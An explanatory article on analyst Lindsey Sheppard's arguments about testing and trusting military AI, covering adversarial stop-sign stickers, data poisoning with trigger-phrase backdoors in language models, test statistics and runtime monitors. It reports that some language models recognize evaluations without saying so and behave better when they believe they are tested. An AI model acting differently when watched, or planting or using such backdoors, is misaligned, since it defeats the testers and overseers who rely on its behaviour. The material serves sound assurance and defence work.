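# Lindsey Sheppard on Trust, Verification and Assurance of Military AI

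## Who is Lindsey Sheppard, and what did she say about trust in military AI?

Lindsey Sheppard is an aerospace engineer who became a defense policy analyst and then a Pentagon official. She wrote about how the US military should adopt artificial intelligence between 2018 and 2020, while at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Much of that writing deals with hiring, software purchasing and badly kept data. She also argued that the armed forces will not benefit much from machine learning until they can test it, secure it and give its users sound reasons to trust it.

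The Defense Department had used AI for decades before she took up the subject, but mostly rule-based programs, in which programmers specify what the machine should do in each case. An engineer can read such a program and argue about whether its rules are right. In machine learning, which drove most of the progress in AI in the 2010s, engineers instead show the software many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the answers they want. The resulting software can do things that nobody knew how to write rules for, such as recognizing a truck from the air, but it has no list of rules for an inspector to review.

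### From simulation work to the Pentagon

Sheppard earned two degrees in aerospace engineering at Georgia Tech, then spent five years in defense research at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory and the Georgia Tech Research Institute. ITIF's *Lindsey Sheppard*, a biographical page from a technology think tank that hosted her on a panel in December 2018, lists her specialties as simulation, system architecture, electronic warfare and radar. Before she wrote about how to evaluate military technology before relying on it, she led the systems engineering on projects that built simulations for such evaluations.

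Sheppard joined CSIS in March 2018 and rose from associate fellow to fellow, according to Ramos-Flynn and Jones in *The Career Ties of Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks*. CSIS now lists her as a former fellow. She left to become special assistant to Kathleen Hicks, who had run her program at CSIS and in 2021 became the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central office for AI, describes Sheppard's Pentagon portfolio in *Lindsey Sheppard*. It covered research, acquisition, the creation of CDAO, and the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of weapons under realistic conditions.

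She later moved to that office. Potomac Officers Club's *Lindsey Sheppard* lists her as deputy director of its Advanced Command and Control Accelerator, a unit that supplies commanders with software and data services for directing forces, while CDAO's biography lists her as director. In that role she spoke at a Hudson Institute event in March 2025. Albon (2025), in *New Defense Department experimentation series targets data integration*, reported her account of the Global Information Dominance Experiments. CDAO held these every 90 days, and operators kept a batch of improved software after each one. The operators helped test the updates on the live networks they used every day, and Sheppard thought this made the software work in the field. Perez, covering the same event for the trade site MeriTalk, quotes her on "putting capability in the hands of the users." She spoke that day about integration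 and speed of delivery, and did not return to the question of whether a machine-learning model deserves its users' trust.

Those remarks are her latest on the public record. CDAO's *Leadership* page did not list her in September 2026, but that alone does not show that she has left the department.

### What she published

Sheppard's writing on AI consists of one long joint report and a handful of short pieces. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, came out in November 2018 and introduced the idea of an "AI ecosystem."

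Early in 2019 Sheppard restated that idea for a general audience in *AI is a national security priority*, an op-ed in The Hill. She mentioned that slight distortions of an image can fool recognition software, and took this as a reason to keep data clean and trustworthy. The example fits her point poorly, since cleaner stored data would not stop an enemy from altering what a camera sees. She later used the same weakness more convincingly as an argument for testing.

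That May she joined a panel on AI and cloud computing at the front line, according to Hudson Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2019). She published a piece in FedTech, a magazine about technology in government, in July 2019. CSIS lists it as *Agencies Must Learn How to Unleash the Potential of AI* and summarizes it as a warning that agencies that fail to deploy AI effectively will leave their workforce and mission behind.

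Sheppard's fullest statement under her own name is *Accelerating the Defense Department's AI Adoption*, a brief that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published in 2020. It covers technology, people, computing, data, policy and budgets. Only a few paragraphs discuss testing machine learning, but they are her most direct writing on the subject. In December 2020 she followed the brief with *Left of Launch*, a paper that, according to CSIS's summary, places the uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise well before any decision to launch.

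### The AI ecosystem

Hunter, Sheppard and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, started from a limit of the technology. AI, they wrote, "remains highly problem-specific and context-dependent," and success in one field has proved hard to carry over even to closely related ones. An agency therefore cannot buy a good algorithm and simply point it at a new task. It needs a good deal around the algorithm, and the authors called this surrounding structure the AI ecosystem. CSIS's abstract gives it four parts:

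- skilled workers, and managers who understand what the technology can do
- the digital means to collect, handle and use data
- a technical foundation of trust, security and reliability
- investment, and a policy framework in which AI can develop

CSIS's project page, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, describes most public and private organizations as "woefully underinvested" in these supports. It calls the shortfall a debt that an organization has to clear before AI will work for it. The research team had held roundtables with people from the defense community, and the diagnosis looks more like that group's informed judgment than a measured result. The idea is also weak as advice because it is so broad. If people, data, trust, money and policy are all necessary, an official with a fixed budget still does not know where to begin.

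Trust, security and reliability are on the list because the authors started from the view that a model's good record in one setting is weak evidence of how it will perform in the next. Each new use therefore needs its own evidence, and somebody has to be able to produce it. Many government uses also have stricter requirements than commercial ones. The list of findings that Thales published includes this point about reliability, along with the point that trust has to extend to the data and the outcomes as well as the algorithm.

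The authors gave government the job of building tools for explainability (finding out why a system gave the answer it did), validation, verification and security. They reasoned that private firms invest where returns come quickly, which leaves the harder and less profitable areas to the state. This is plausible for an online shop, which loses a sale when it makes a bad recommendation. It is less convincing for makers of aircraft or medical devices, who also have to show that their products are safe and who pay for the tools to do it. The argument is strongest for problems specific to the military, such as an enemy trying to deceive the system, or test data too secret for an outside company to see.

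The report also gave advice on faster hiring and security clearances, budgeting for software, and working with allies. It urged the government to spread its investments across smaller data-science firms, on the grounds that nobody could know where the breakthroughs would come from.

Thales USA, the American arm of a French defense and electronics company, paid for the report. Thales calls the report independent and promotes its own "responsible, ethical and explainable AI" in the same press release. The company therefore had a commercial interest in the subject, though nothing public suggests that it shaped the findings. None of the findings can be attributed to Sheppard alone, because Andrew Hunter, who later ran acquisition for the Air Force, directed the project, and CSIS also names Robert Karlen and Leonardo Balieiro. Her op-ed does show that she adopted the ecosystem idea as her own.

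### Checking a machine that finds trucks

Sheppard's favorite example of military AI that worked was Project Maven. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work started it in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the software marks possible targets in the video with yellow boxes, and a human analyst checks the labels. Google, the first industry partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place.

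In The Hill, Sheppard wrote that Maven succeeded because the military already had a trove of video and image recognition had just become good enough to use on it. Parts of the ecosystem were therefore in place before the project began. Neither the op-ed nor the CFR brief gives an error rate. Maven was a success in the sense that the military adopted it and kept developing it, but this does not show that its labels were right.

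A simplified vehicle finder like Maven's can explain the terms she uses. *Machine learning* is software whose behavior comes from fitting to data, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote. For the vehicle finder, people draw boxes around the vehicles in thousands of frames, and training adjusts the model until it draws much the same boxes by itself.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. Suppose a contract calls for software that finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in clear daylight video. Engineers run the model on labeled frames that they kept out of training, count the vehicles it finds, and pass it if it finds at least 95 of every 100.

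*Validation* means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The analysts may be looking for trucks under netting on snowy ground at dusk, and software that met every line of the contract may not help them. Or it may draw boxes around so many tractors that they stop paying attention. Trials with operators on their own networks, like those Sheppard described in 2025, can reveal these problems when a count of labeled frames would not.

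*Test and evaluation* means running the system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. Testers would vary the altitude, the weather and the type of vehicle. They would count misses and false alarms separately, because overlooking a missile launcher and mistaking a bus for one are very different errors. Specialists often group all these activities as TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

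The work should produce *assurance*, which is evidence, and an argument from it, that the system will behave acceptably in a stated use. For the vehicle finder, the argument might be that in daylight, over this region, with an analyst checking every box, the software misses few enough vehicles to be useful for surveillance. That argument would not cover using the software to choose what to bomb. This distinction now matters in practice because Maven's descendant, the Maven Smart System, lets a user go from a detected object to ordering a strike on it in the same interface. CSIS reports that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) describes the original project as defunct and its successor as a foundation of the Pentagon's plans for command and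 control.

David Sparrow, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, discussed the limits of testing on the panel that launched the 2018 report. According to INFORMS's *Nurturing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he compared AI with artillery, pointing out that an army that wants shells to fail less than once in 10 million shots cannot fire 100 million to check. If each shell fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent shots is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* of one in 10 million, that chance drops below 5 percent only after about 30 million shots, so a test would need at least that many even if no shell failed. Shell testers can use fewer shots because they have a theory of which conditions stress a shell most and can concentrate on those. "We don't have a theory like that for AI," Sparrow said. He was a guest on the panel and did not write the report, but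 he stated a reason for its call for new tools that the published findings only imply.

### The argument in four steps

The steps below reconstruct Sheppard's argument from the CFR brief, supported by the joint report's reasoning about private incentives. She did not number the steps herself.

1. Machine learning fails in unfamiliar ways. Sheppard called AI an immature technology that is generally useful only in the situations it was made for. Data and training methods built for one use mostly do not transfer to another, and people who misunderstand this may lean on the software too heavily.

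2. Adversaries can exploit the failures. Her example is a sticker on a stop sign that leads a self-driving car to read it as a speed limit. An enemy has every reason to look for the military equivalent.

3. The Defense Department lacked the means to check. It had no system, she wrote, for testing and evaluating the security of AI and machine learning, and so could not accurately judge the quality and safety of what vendors sold it. Its purchasing rules made matters worse by treating a product as finished on delivery, when AI needs constant revision as new data and new weaknesses turn up. The whole case leans heavily on this claim about the department, and she asserted it without any inventory of the test facilities that existed.

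4. The department must therefore build those means itself if it wants AI it can use. Companies had too little incentive to do the work, so she asked the department to pay for research on security, verification and validation, and test and evaluation. The condition matters. Sheppard wanted the military to adopt AI faster, as the title of her brief makes plain, and she valued testing as a way to get there. Someone who doubted that the armed forces should use machine learning at all could grant her everything about failure, deception and missing tests, and conclude that they should leave it alone.

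## Why did she think machine learning was unreliable and easy to attack?

Sheppard called for testing because she thought that machine-learning models rarely work outside the use their makers intended, that an enemy can fool them, and that the Defense Department's data was too poor to build good ones. The first claim is the broadest and has held up least well over time.

### When the scenes change

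The usual reason a model fails in a new setting is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data engineers used to train or test it and the data it meets in use. Training the vehicle finder, for example, means searching for the model with the lowest average penalty for wrong labels on the video frames in the training set. If those frames mostly show desert at midday, the hard shadow beside each truck is an excellent clue, and the model may come to depend on it. Held-out frames from the same desert contain the same shadows, so the model passes its test. If the unit then moves somewhere snowy and overcast, the trucks cast no clear shadows and the same model misses them.

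A score can also fall sharply when only the mix of scenes changes. Suppose the model finds 95 percent of vehicles on sand and 50 percent on snow. In a test with nine vehicles on sand for every one on snow, it finds 90.5 percent. If the ratio is reversed, it finds 54.5 percent.

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a real case that Military Times dates to 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program first used data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant. Its testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and it was right about 25 percent of the time. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result does not show which change caused the poor performance. The program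 rated its confidence at 90 percent, so an operator who relied on that score would have had no warning. Developers of driverless cars can fix this kind of failure by filming more streets, but the Air Force cannot easily do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles.

Project Maven, Sheppard's example of success, had a similar weakness. *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in tests Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The system's training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain.

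These cases support a narrow version of Sheppard's claim, that a model's accuracy may fall when conditions change. In the CFR brief she claimed more broadly that what engineers build for one use will generally not transfer to another. That was too strong even in 2020, when engineers were already saving time by taking networks that others had trained and adapting them to new jobs. Route Fifty's *Building better AI* (2019) quotes Alstott, an official at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services: "We often grab an existing neural network off GitHub," the public site for sharing software.

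By late 2026 the broad claim is wrong. Companies now train one large model on a huge range of material, and their customers use it for tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Anthropic's Claude is one such model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System and suggested targets in the war with Iran. Armed forces also no longer treat the technology as "immature". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls AI integral to modernizing targeting in the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain.

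Wide use does not show how often the suggestions are right, and on that question the narrow claim holds. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, staff officers and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that the humans produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. This would be more informative alongside a count of the human plans that would have failed, but it does show that a tool can be fast and versatile at a military task and still need someone to check its work.

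General-purpose training makes unfamiliar conditions rarer but does not eliminate them. National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. A very large model may make the problem harder to spot. The engineers who built the vehicle finder could look through their own frames and notice that none showed snow, but a military customer that buys access to a commercial model usually cannot inspect the training data, and so cannot tell which of its tasks are new to the model. One response is to keep to narrow uses in which operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. Cropsey, an Air Force leader interviewed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, favors this approach.

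### What the stickers did

Distribution shift happens by accident. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often only slightly, so that a model misreads it. During training, engineers hold the pictures fixed and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce its error. An attacker does the reverse, holding the model fixed and adjusting the picture to increase the error:

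maximize *J*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label, δ the change to the picture and *J* the model's error. The limit ε keeps the change small. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate whether making each pixel lighter or darker raises the error, then nudge every pixel in that direction. Each nudge has very little effect, but a picture has many thousands of pixels, and the small effects add up.

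The stop-sign example in the CFR brief goes back to Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a particular wrong answer, so they minimized the error measured against a false label *y*\*, "Speed Limit 45." They also needed a change that would survive printing and work from many positions. In simplified form, they looked for the δ that minimizes

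λ‖*M*·δ‖ + *N* + average of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*·δ)), *y*\*)

The average runs over many images *xᵢ* of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, and *Tᵢ* shifts and tilts the stickers to match each one. *M* is a mask that limits the change to chosen patches of the sign. *N* penalizes colors a printer cannot reproduce, and λ sets the weight given to the size of the change. The researchers first let the change spread over the whole sign to find where the model was most sensitive. They then put black and white stickers there, in shapes a passerby would take for graffiti.

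They built two sign classifiers to attack, one with 91 percent accuracy on its test images and the other with 95.7 percent. The stickers made the first classifier read a real stop sign as a 45 mph limit in all 15 stationary photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. The researchers then fixed a smartphone to a car, drove toward the sign at up to 20 mph and sampled every tenth frame of the video. The attack worked in 84.8 percent of those frames. The stickers made the second classifier read the sign as a limit of 80 in 80 percent of the stationary photographs and 87.5 percent of the frames. Both classifiers read the sign correctly when it had no stickers.

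Sheppard wrote that such stickers "easily" deceive the vision systems of autonomous vehicles, "causing the car to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs," but no car made that mistake in this study. A person drove while the phone recorded. The researchers later cropped the sign out of each frame by hand and gave it to a classifier whose internals they knew completely. When they cropped less carefully, the attack produced the intended label less often, with the average rate falling to 70 percent on one classifier and 60 percent on the other.

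Her wording was common at the time. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a technical review, described the altered sign as confusing an autonomous vehicle. The Belfer Center (2019), a policy institute at Harvard, warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light.

The difference matters because a car has to find the sign in a busy street before labeling it. Software that does both is called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the result stated in its title, but Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool one popular detector.

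### Tests on cars that people can buy

Sheppard could have cited better evidence. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system on the road, without any access to the system's internals, but this was only one car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks, including the one from the sticker study, on four recent car models from popular brands. They computed the stickers on publicly available detectors and hoped the same patterns would work on the cars' secret ones. They were trying to stop the car from registering a stop sign or a 25 mph sign at all, rather than make it read one as the other.

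They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, three times each, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28. The success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues.

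Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even when the researchers removed it for a full minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach. If it works 90 percent of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35 percent. Planting a false sign is much easier because one false detection is enough. An attack that works just 10 percent of the time at each of those moments would succeed about 65 percent of the time.

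This cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without such a memory resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled had such a memory. The arithmetic still applies to military systems. If a targeting system kept its detections in the same way, an enemy would find it easier to plant decoys than to hide real launchers.

The weakness Sheppard described is real, but "easily" is wrong for the cars in this study. A military buyer should still take little comfort from the 6.67 percent success rate, because it averages attacks that always fail with attacks that always succeed, and an enemy who finds an attack that always succeeds will use only that one.

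### Bad data and planted data

Sheppard complained that the department often did not gather the data that AI needs, and that the data it had was "siloed, flawed, and unstructured." Breaking Defense's *Big bad data achilles heel of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported similar concerns from an event that year, where officials from the Army and two intelligence agencies warned of datasets that were too small, mislabeled or deliberately falsified.

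A February 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children, showed how much harm siloed data can do. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US investigators considered American forces likely responsible, though the military had not officially acknowledged it. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the United States had classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

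Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"), cites a Bloomberg investigation that lists Maven, outdated data and satellite images among the things the Pentagon relied on. How much the software contributed is unclear. Even a model that recognized buildings perfectly could still have passed on the wrong label if it relied on an incorrect database entry. An automatic check against public maps, which some targeting experts now propose, might have caught the error.

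An enemy can also deliberately plant examples in a training set so that the model learns something its builders did not intend. This is called *data poisoning*. For the vehicle finder, an enemy might add frames of trucks with a certain painted mark and label them as empty ground. The model would then detect ordinary trucks but miss any truck with the mark. Engineers call this hidden response a backdoor. Ordinary tests will probably miss it, because only the attacker knows to put the mark in a test frame.

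Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models, which learn from text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense.

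One hundred documents were not enough for the attack to work. With 250, it worked at every model size tested, although the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

Making a model produce gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a far larger, leading model to steal data. However, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

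Outsiders can add material to the public web far more easily than to a classified archive of drone video, so the danger to the department comes largely through models and datasets it takes from elsewhere. Sheppard's advice to join up the department's silos and bring in more outside data would fix the kind of failure seen at Minab, but it would also give attackers more ways to plant bad examples in its data. In The Hill she acknowledged a need for "balancing security and access," but didn't say how to do it.

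### Counter-AI

In one sentence of the CFR brief, Sheppard concluded that if models are this easy to mislead, an opponent's models are too. She wanted research on "counter-AI" techniques to defend the department's own systems and attack the weak points in an opponent's systems. Some defensive work was already under way. Route Fifty described an IARPA program in 2019 to detect models that had learned from tampered data.

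The two aims rely on the same knowledge but conflict. Suppose a government laboratory finds a pattern that hides a truck from an enemy's drone software. If it warns American suppliers, they can look for the same flaw in their own products, but the warning may leak and the enemy may fix the problem. If it doesn't warn them, American systems may be left with the same flaw. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes how developers everywhere use the same tools and datasets, which makes a common flaw more likely. Wang and colleagues had no enemy to exploit, so they told the manufacturer of the car they had fooled.

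The better choice depends largely on how well attacks carry over from one model to another. If most fail on an unfamiliar system, as they did on the four cars, the department can keep an attack secret at little risk to its own equipment. Secrecy is much more dangerous if both sides have adapted the same public model. Disclosure may also achieve less than it does with ordinary software, where the maker can usually repair a bug once someone reports it. The Belfer Center traced these attacks to limits in the algorithms that nobody could yet fix. A supplier that learns of an attack may only be able to add a second sensor or tell operators when to distrust the first.

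## What would give an operator good reason to trust a military AI system?

Telling operators when to distrust a sensor is close to something Hunter and colleagues asked for in 2018. Thales lists three findings on trust from their report: the need for transparency depends on the application, trust has to cover algorithms, data and outcomes, and users have to understand how an enemy can spoof the system. The list gives each finding a single line, so what it requires of a tester or an operator is open to interpretation.

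### What the three findings ask for

Transparency here means being able to see how a system reached its output. Software that predicts when a truck engine will need a new part needs little of it, because testers can compare its predictions with the engines that broke down, and a mechanic who knows that record can decide how far to rely on it. An officer deciding whether to strike a building gets no such feedback beforehand, and so needs to see the image behind the software's label, the date of the image and any other data the software used. Testers then have to find out whether this information helps people catch wrong labels, since an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

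The finding on algorithms, data and outcomes implies that checking only one of them is not enough. An outdated database entry, like the one for the school building at Minab, could make even a flawless algorithm produce the wrong result. Testers therefore have to check that the data is labeled correctly and that its examples cover the places where the unit will operate. Operators need at least a summary of where the data came from, how old it is and what it leaves out.

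Outcomes can go wrong even when the data and the algorithm are fine. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only the share of attacks it detects, training will push it to sound the alarm on slight evidence. If it took a sample every minute and gave a false alarm on 1 percent of clean ones, troops would have to put on their masks about 14 times a day. They would soon ignore the alarm, making the detector useless even though it met its contract.

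Testers have to look for spoofing attacks before an enemy does and turn what they find into advice that operators can act on. Such advice helps only when testers can describe a particular attack and the operator has some other way to check, as in "A painted panel can hide a truck from this software, so check the infrared picture." A general warning that AI can be fooled might only lead operators to reject correct labels. Operators also can't see some attacks, such as one that makes every pixel of an image a shade too dark.

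### Justified confidence

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress, took up the same problem in its 2021 final report. The chapter on testing, summarized in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, takes its main term from an international software standard. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and calls for stronger grounds the more people depend on the system. The 2018 findings list what the evidence should cover, and the standard adds a rule for how much there should be. Software that finds vehicles in video needs less evidence when it sorts footage for an analyst than when it chooses targets.

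The term also separates confidence from the reasons for it. Operators may trust a system because it is fast or because their commander likes it, and the commission noted that people tend to trust machines too much or too little. A survey showing that operators trust a system is therefore not evidence that they should. *Justified trust* would be reliance that goes no further than the evidence supports. The phrase fits Sheppard's warning about overreliance, though it is not hers.

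The commission asked how much confidence in the machine is enough, and left the answer to the officials responsible in each case. That is reasonable, since a wrong forecast about spare parts has very different consequences from a wrong target. But it means an official can fully endorse the principle without knowing whether a given system is ready.

### What a clean test record proves

The calculation behind David Sparrow's artillery example works for any system. Testers take the chance that a system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without failing, and set it at 5 percent, the usual cutoff for ruling a failure rate out:

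(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than 1 percent of the time. They could still be wrong, because a system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would pass 300 trials in a row about once in 20 attempts. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would take about 470 trials.

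The number of trials grows quickly as the target gets stricter, reaching about 30 million for Sparrow's shells. Shell testers can run fewer because they can use theory to choose which conditions to test. According to INFORMS, Sparrow saw no such theory for machine learning, whose outputs he called "more like hunches than solutions to logical problems."

He made this remark in 2019, and the Department of Defense guidebook made much the same point in 2025. Aircraft engineers know to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound, and designers of voice links know that conversation suffers as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, according to the guidebook, no theory predicts where performance will change in this way. Failures can be scattered among ordinary conditions, so a system that works at both extremes may still fail between them.

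### Where the formula breaks down

The bound of 3/*n* holds only if the trials are independent. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one parked truck are closer to one trial than to 300.

The trials must also have the same mix of conditions as real use, so their results may not hold under distribution shift. Trials over desert, even without a failure, don't show how often the system would fail over snow. Testers can address this by testing each combination of conditions separately, but that takes many more trials. Five kinds of terrain, four altitudes and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations, and 300 failure-free trials of each would come to 18,000.

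An active enemy causes a different problem, because the formula describes cases that come up by chance. If a model misreads one image in a million, 300 random trials will almost certainly not include that image, and the bound on the average error rate will still be correct. But an enemy who finds the image can show it to the model every time.

For this reason the Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Traditional experiments, which test at planned points and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, may be good enough for the average. For the worst case, testers need red teams, who play the enemy, or software that uses the result of each test to choose a more damaging one. These searches can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is none. In some cases mathematicians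 can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer for a given image. Such a proof covers every change below that size, including any an enemy could make, but not larger changes such as those caused by snowfall.

Some recent language models also recognize when someone is testing them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes evidence that models behave better when they believe they are being tested. Good test results may therefore not carry over to use.

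### Relying on the machine at the right times

An operator can have good reason to trust an imperfect system if they have a good idea of when it is likely to be wrong. A hypothetical classifier labels vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time in clear conditions and 60 percent in degraded ones, such as dust or fog. An operator working alone is right 80 percent of the time in both. If 70 percent of cases are clear, always following the classifier gives 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60, or 84.5 percent correct. Following it only in clear conditions gives 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80, or 90.5 percent. The table also shows the results for a unit that moves somewhere with worse weather.

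| What the operator does | Correct when 70% of cases are clear | Correct when 30% of cases are clear |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| Never follows the machine | 80% | 80% |
| Follows it only in clear conditions | 90.5% | 84.5% |

Always following the classifier is better than ignoring it at the first location but worse at the second, even though neither the classifier nor the operator has changed. An operator who knows only the classifier's average score from the first location would have no reason to be more careful after the move.

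The gain from switching depends on how well the operator can tell the two conditions apart. If the operator misjudges each condition more than about 36 percent of the time, always following the machine works better. The machine's confidence score may not help, because it can be too high, as it was in the Air Force targeting program.

The operator must also stay good at the job. If people who work with the classifier get out of practice and their accuracy in degraded conditions falls from 80 to 60 percent, switching gains nothing over always following the machine. Defense One (2026) found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon is trying to maintain its users' skills or even monitoring how AI affects them. Without that monitoring, commanders cannot know whether the human check they rely on still works.

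### Testing after purchase

Sheppard gave two reasons for improving AI constantly after purchase: new data and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both can make old test results misleading. If an enemy repaints its trucks or buys a different model, the vehicle finder's failure rate may rise even if the software hasn't changed. If engineers retrain the software to recognize the new trucks, they adjust the same internal numbers it uses for everything else, so it may get worse at something it used to do well. They can't use the 300 clean trials to rule this out, because those trials tested the old version.

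The standard remedy is regression testing, in which testers rerun old tests on every new version. A team might keep a bank of labeled images, including every one the software has misclassified, and run the whole set automatically overnight. This takes little effort, but the team must keep adding new images, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same set are in effect training it on the test.

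Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wants testing to continue throughout a system's life. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he says that updates may soon arrive within hours or days, whereas older military software changed every couple of years. He doubts that each update can go back to a central test facility during a war, and suggests that combat units might have their own qualified AI testers. This would be faster, and a unit's tester would know the local conditions. But a unit that needs the software that night would be under pressure to approve it, and its tester would work for the commander who wants to use it.

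### Building a system that needs less trust

The Department of Defense guidebook also describes *runtime assurance*, a design that reduces the damage from a model's mistakes. It pairs a machine-learning model with a simpler, more dependable program, and a monitor switches between them as the system runs. The monitor might check whether the current input resembles anything in the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would flip the answer. It does automatically what the careful operator did in the classifier example.

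Suppose the model makes a dangerous error on 5 percent of inputs and the monitor catches nine out of ten of those errors. Dangerous errors then get through on only 0.5 percent of inputs, provided the backup can handle every case it receives. The monitor may do much worse if it tends to fail on the same inputs as the model. Testers therefore have to test the monitor, the backup and the switch to it, as well as the model. If the backup is a person, they also have to check that this person is alert enough to take over in time.

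The guidebook says that good test results are not enough when people and machines work as a team. Tests cover too few of the possible situations, so testers also need to know whether the system made a good decision for a valid reason. For example, if testers found that the vehicle finder was relying on shadows, they would know not to trust it under cloud. But the tools for explaining a model's decisions mostly serve its users, and according to the guidebook they are of limited help in planning tests or diagnosing failures.

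Its advice fits classifiers like the original Maven software better than it fits language models. It calls testing generative AI a discipline "still in its infancy" and leaves most of the subject to later editions, but a year later Claude was suggesting targets in the war with Iran.

### From the simulator to the cockpit

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, learned how misleading simulator results can be when it moved dogfighting software into a real aircraft. In August 2020, the winning program in a DARPA competition beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded such software onto the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard, in December 2022.

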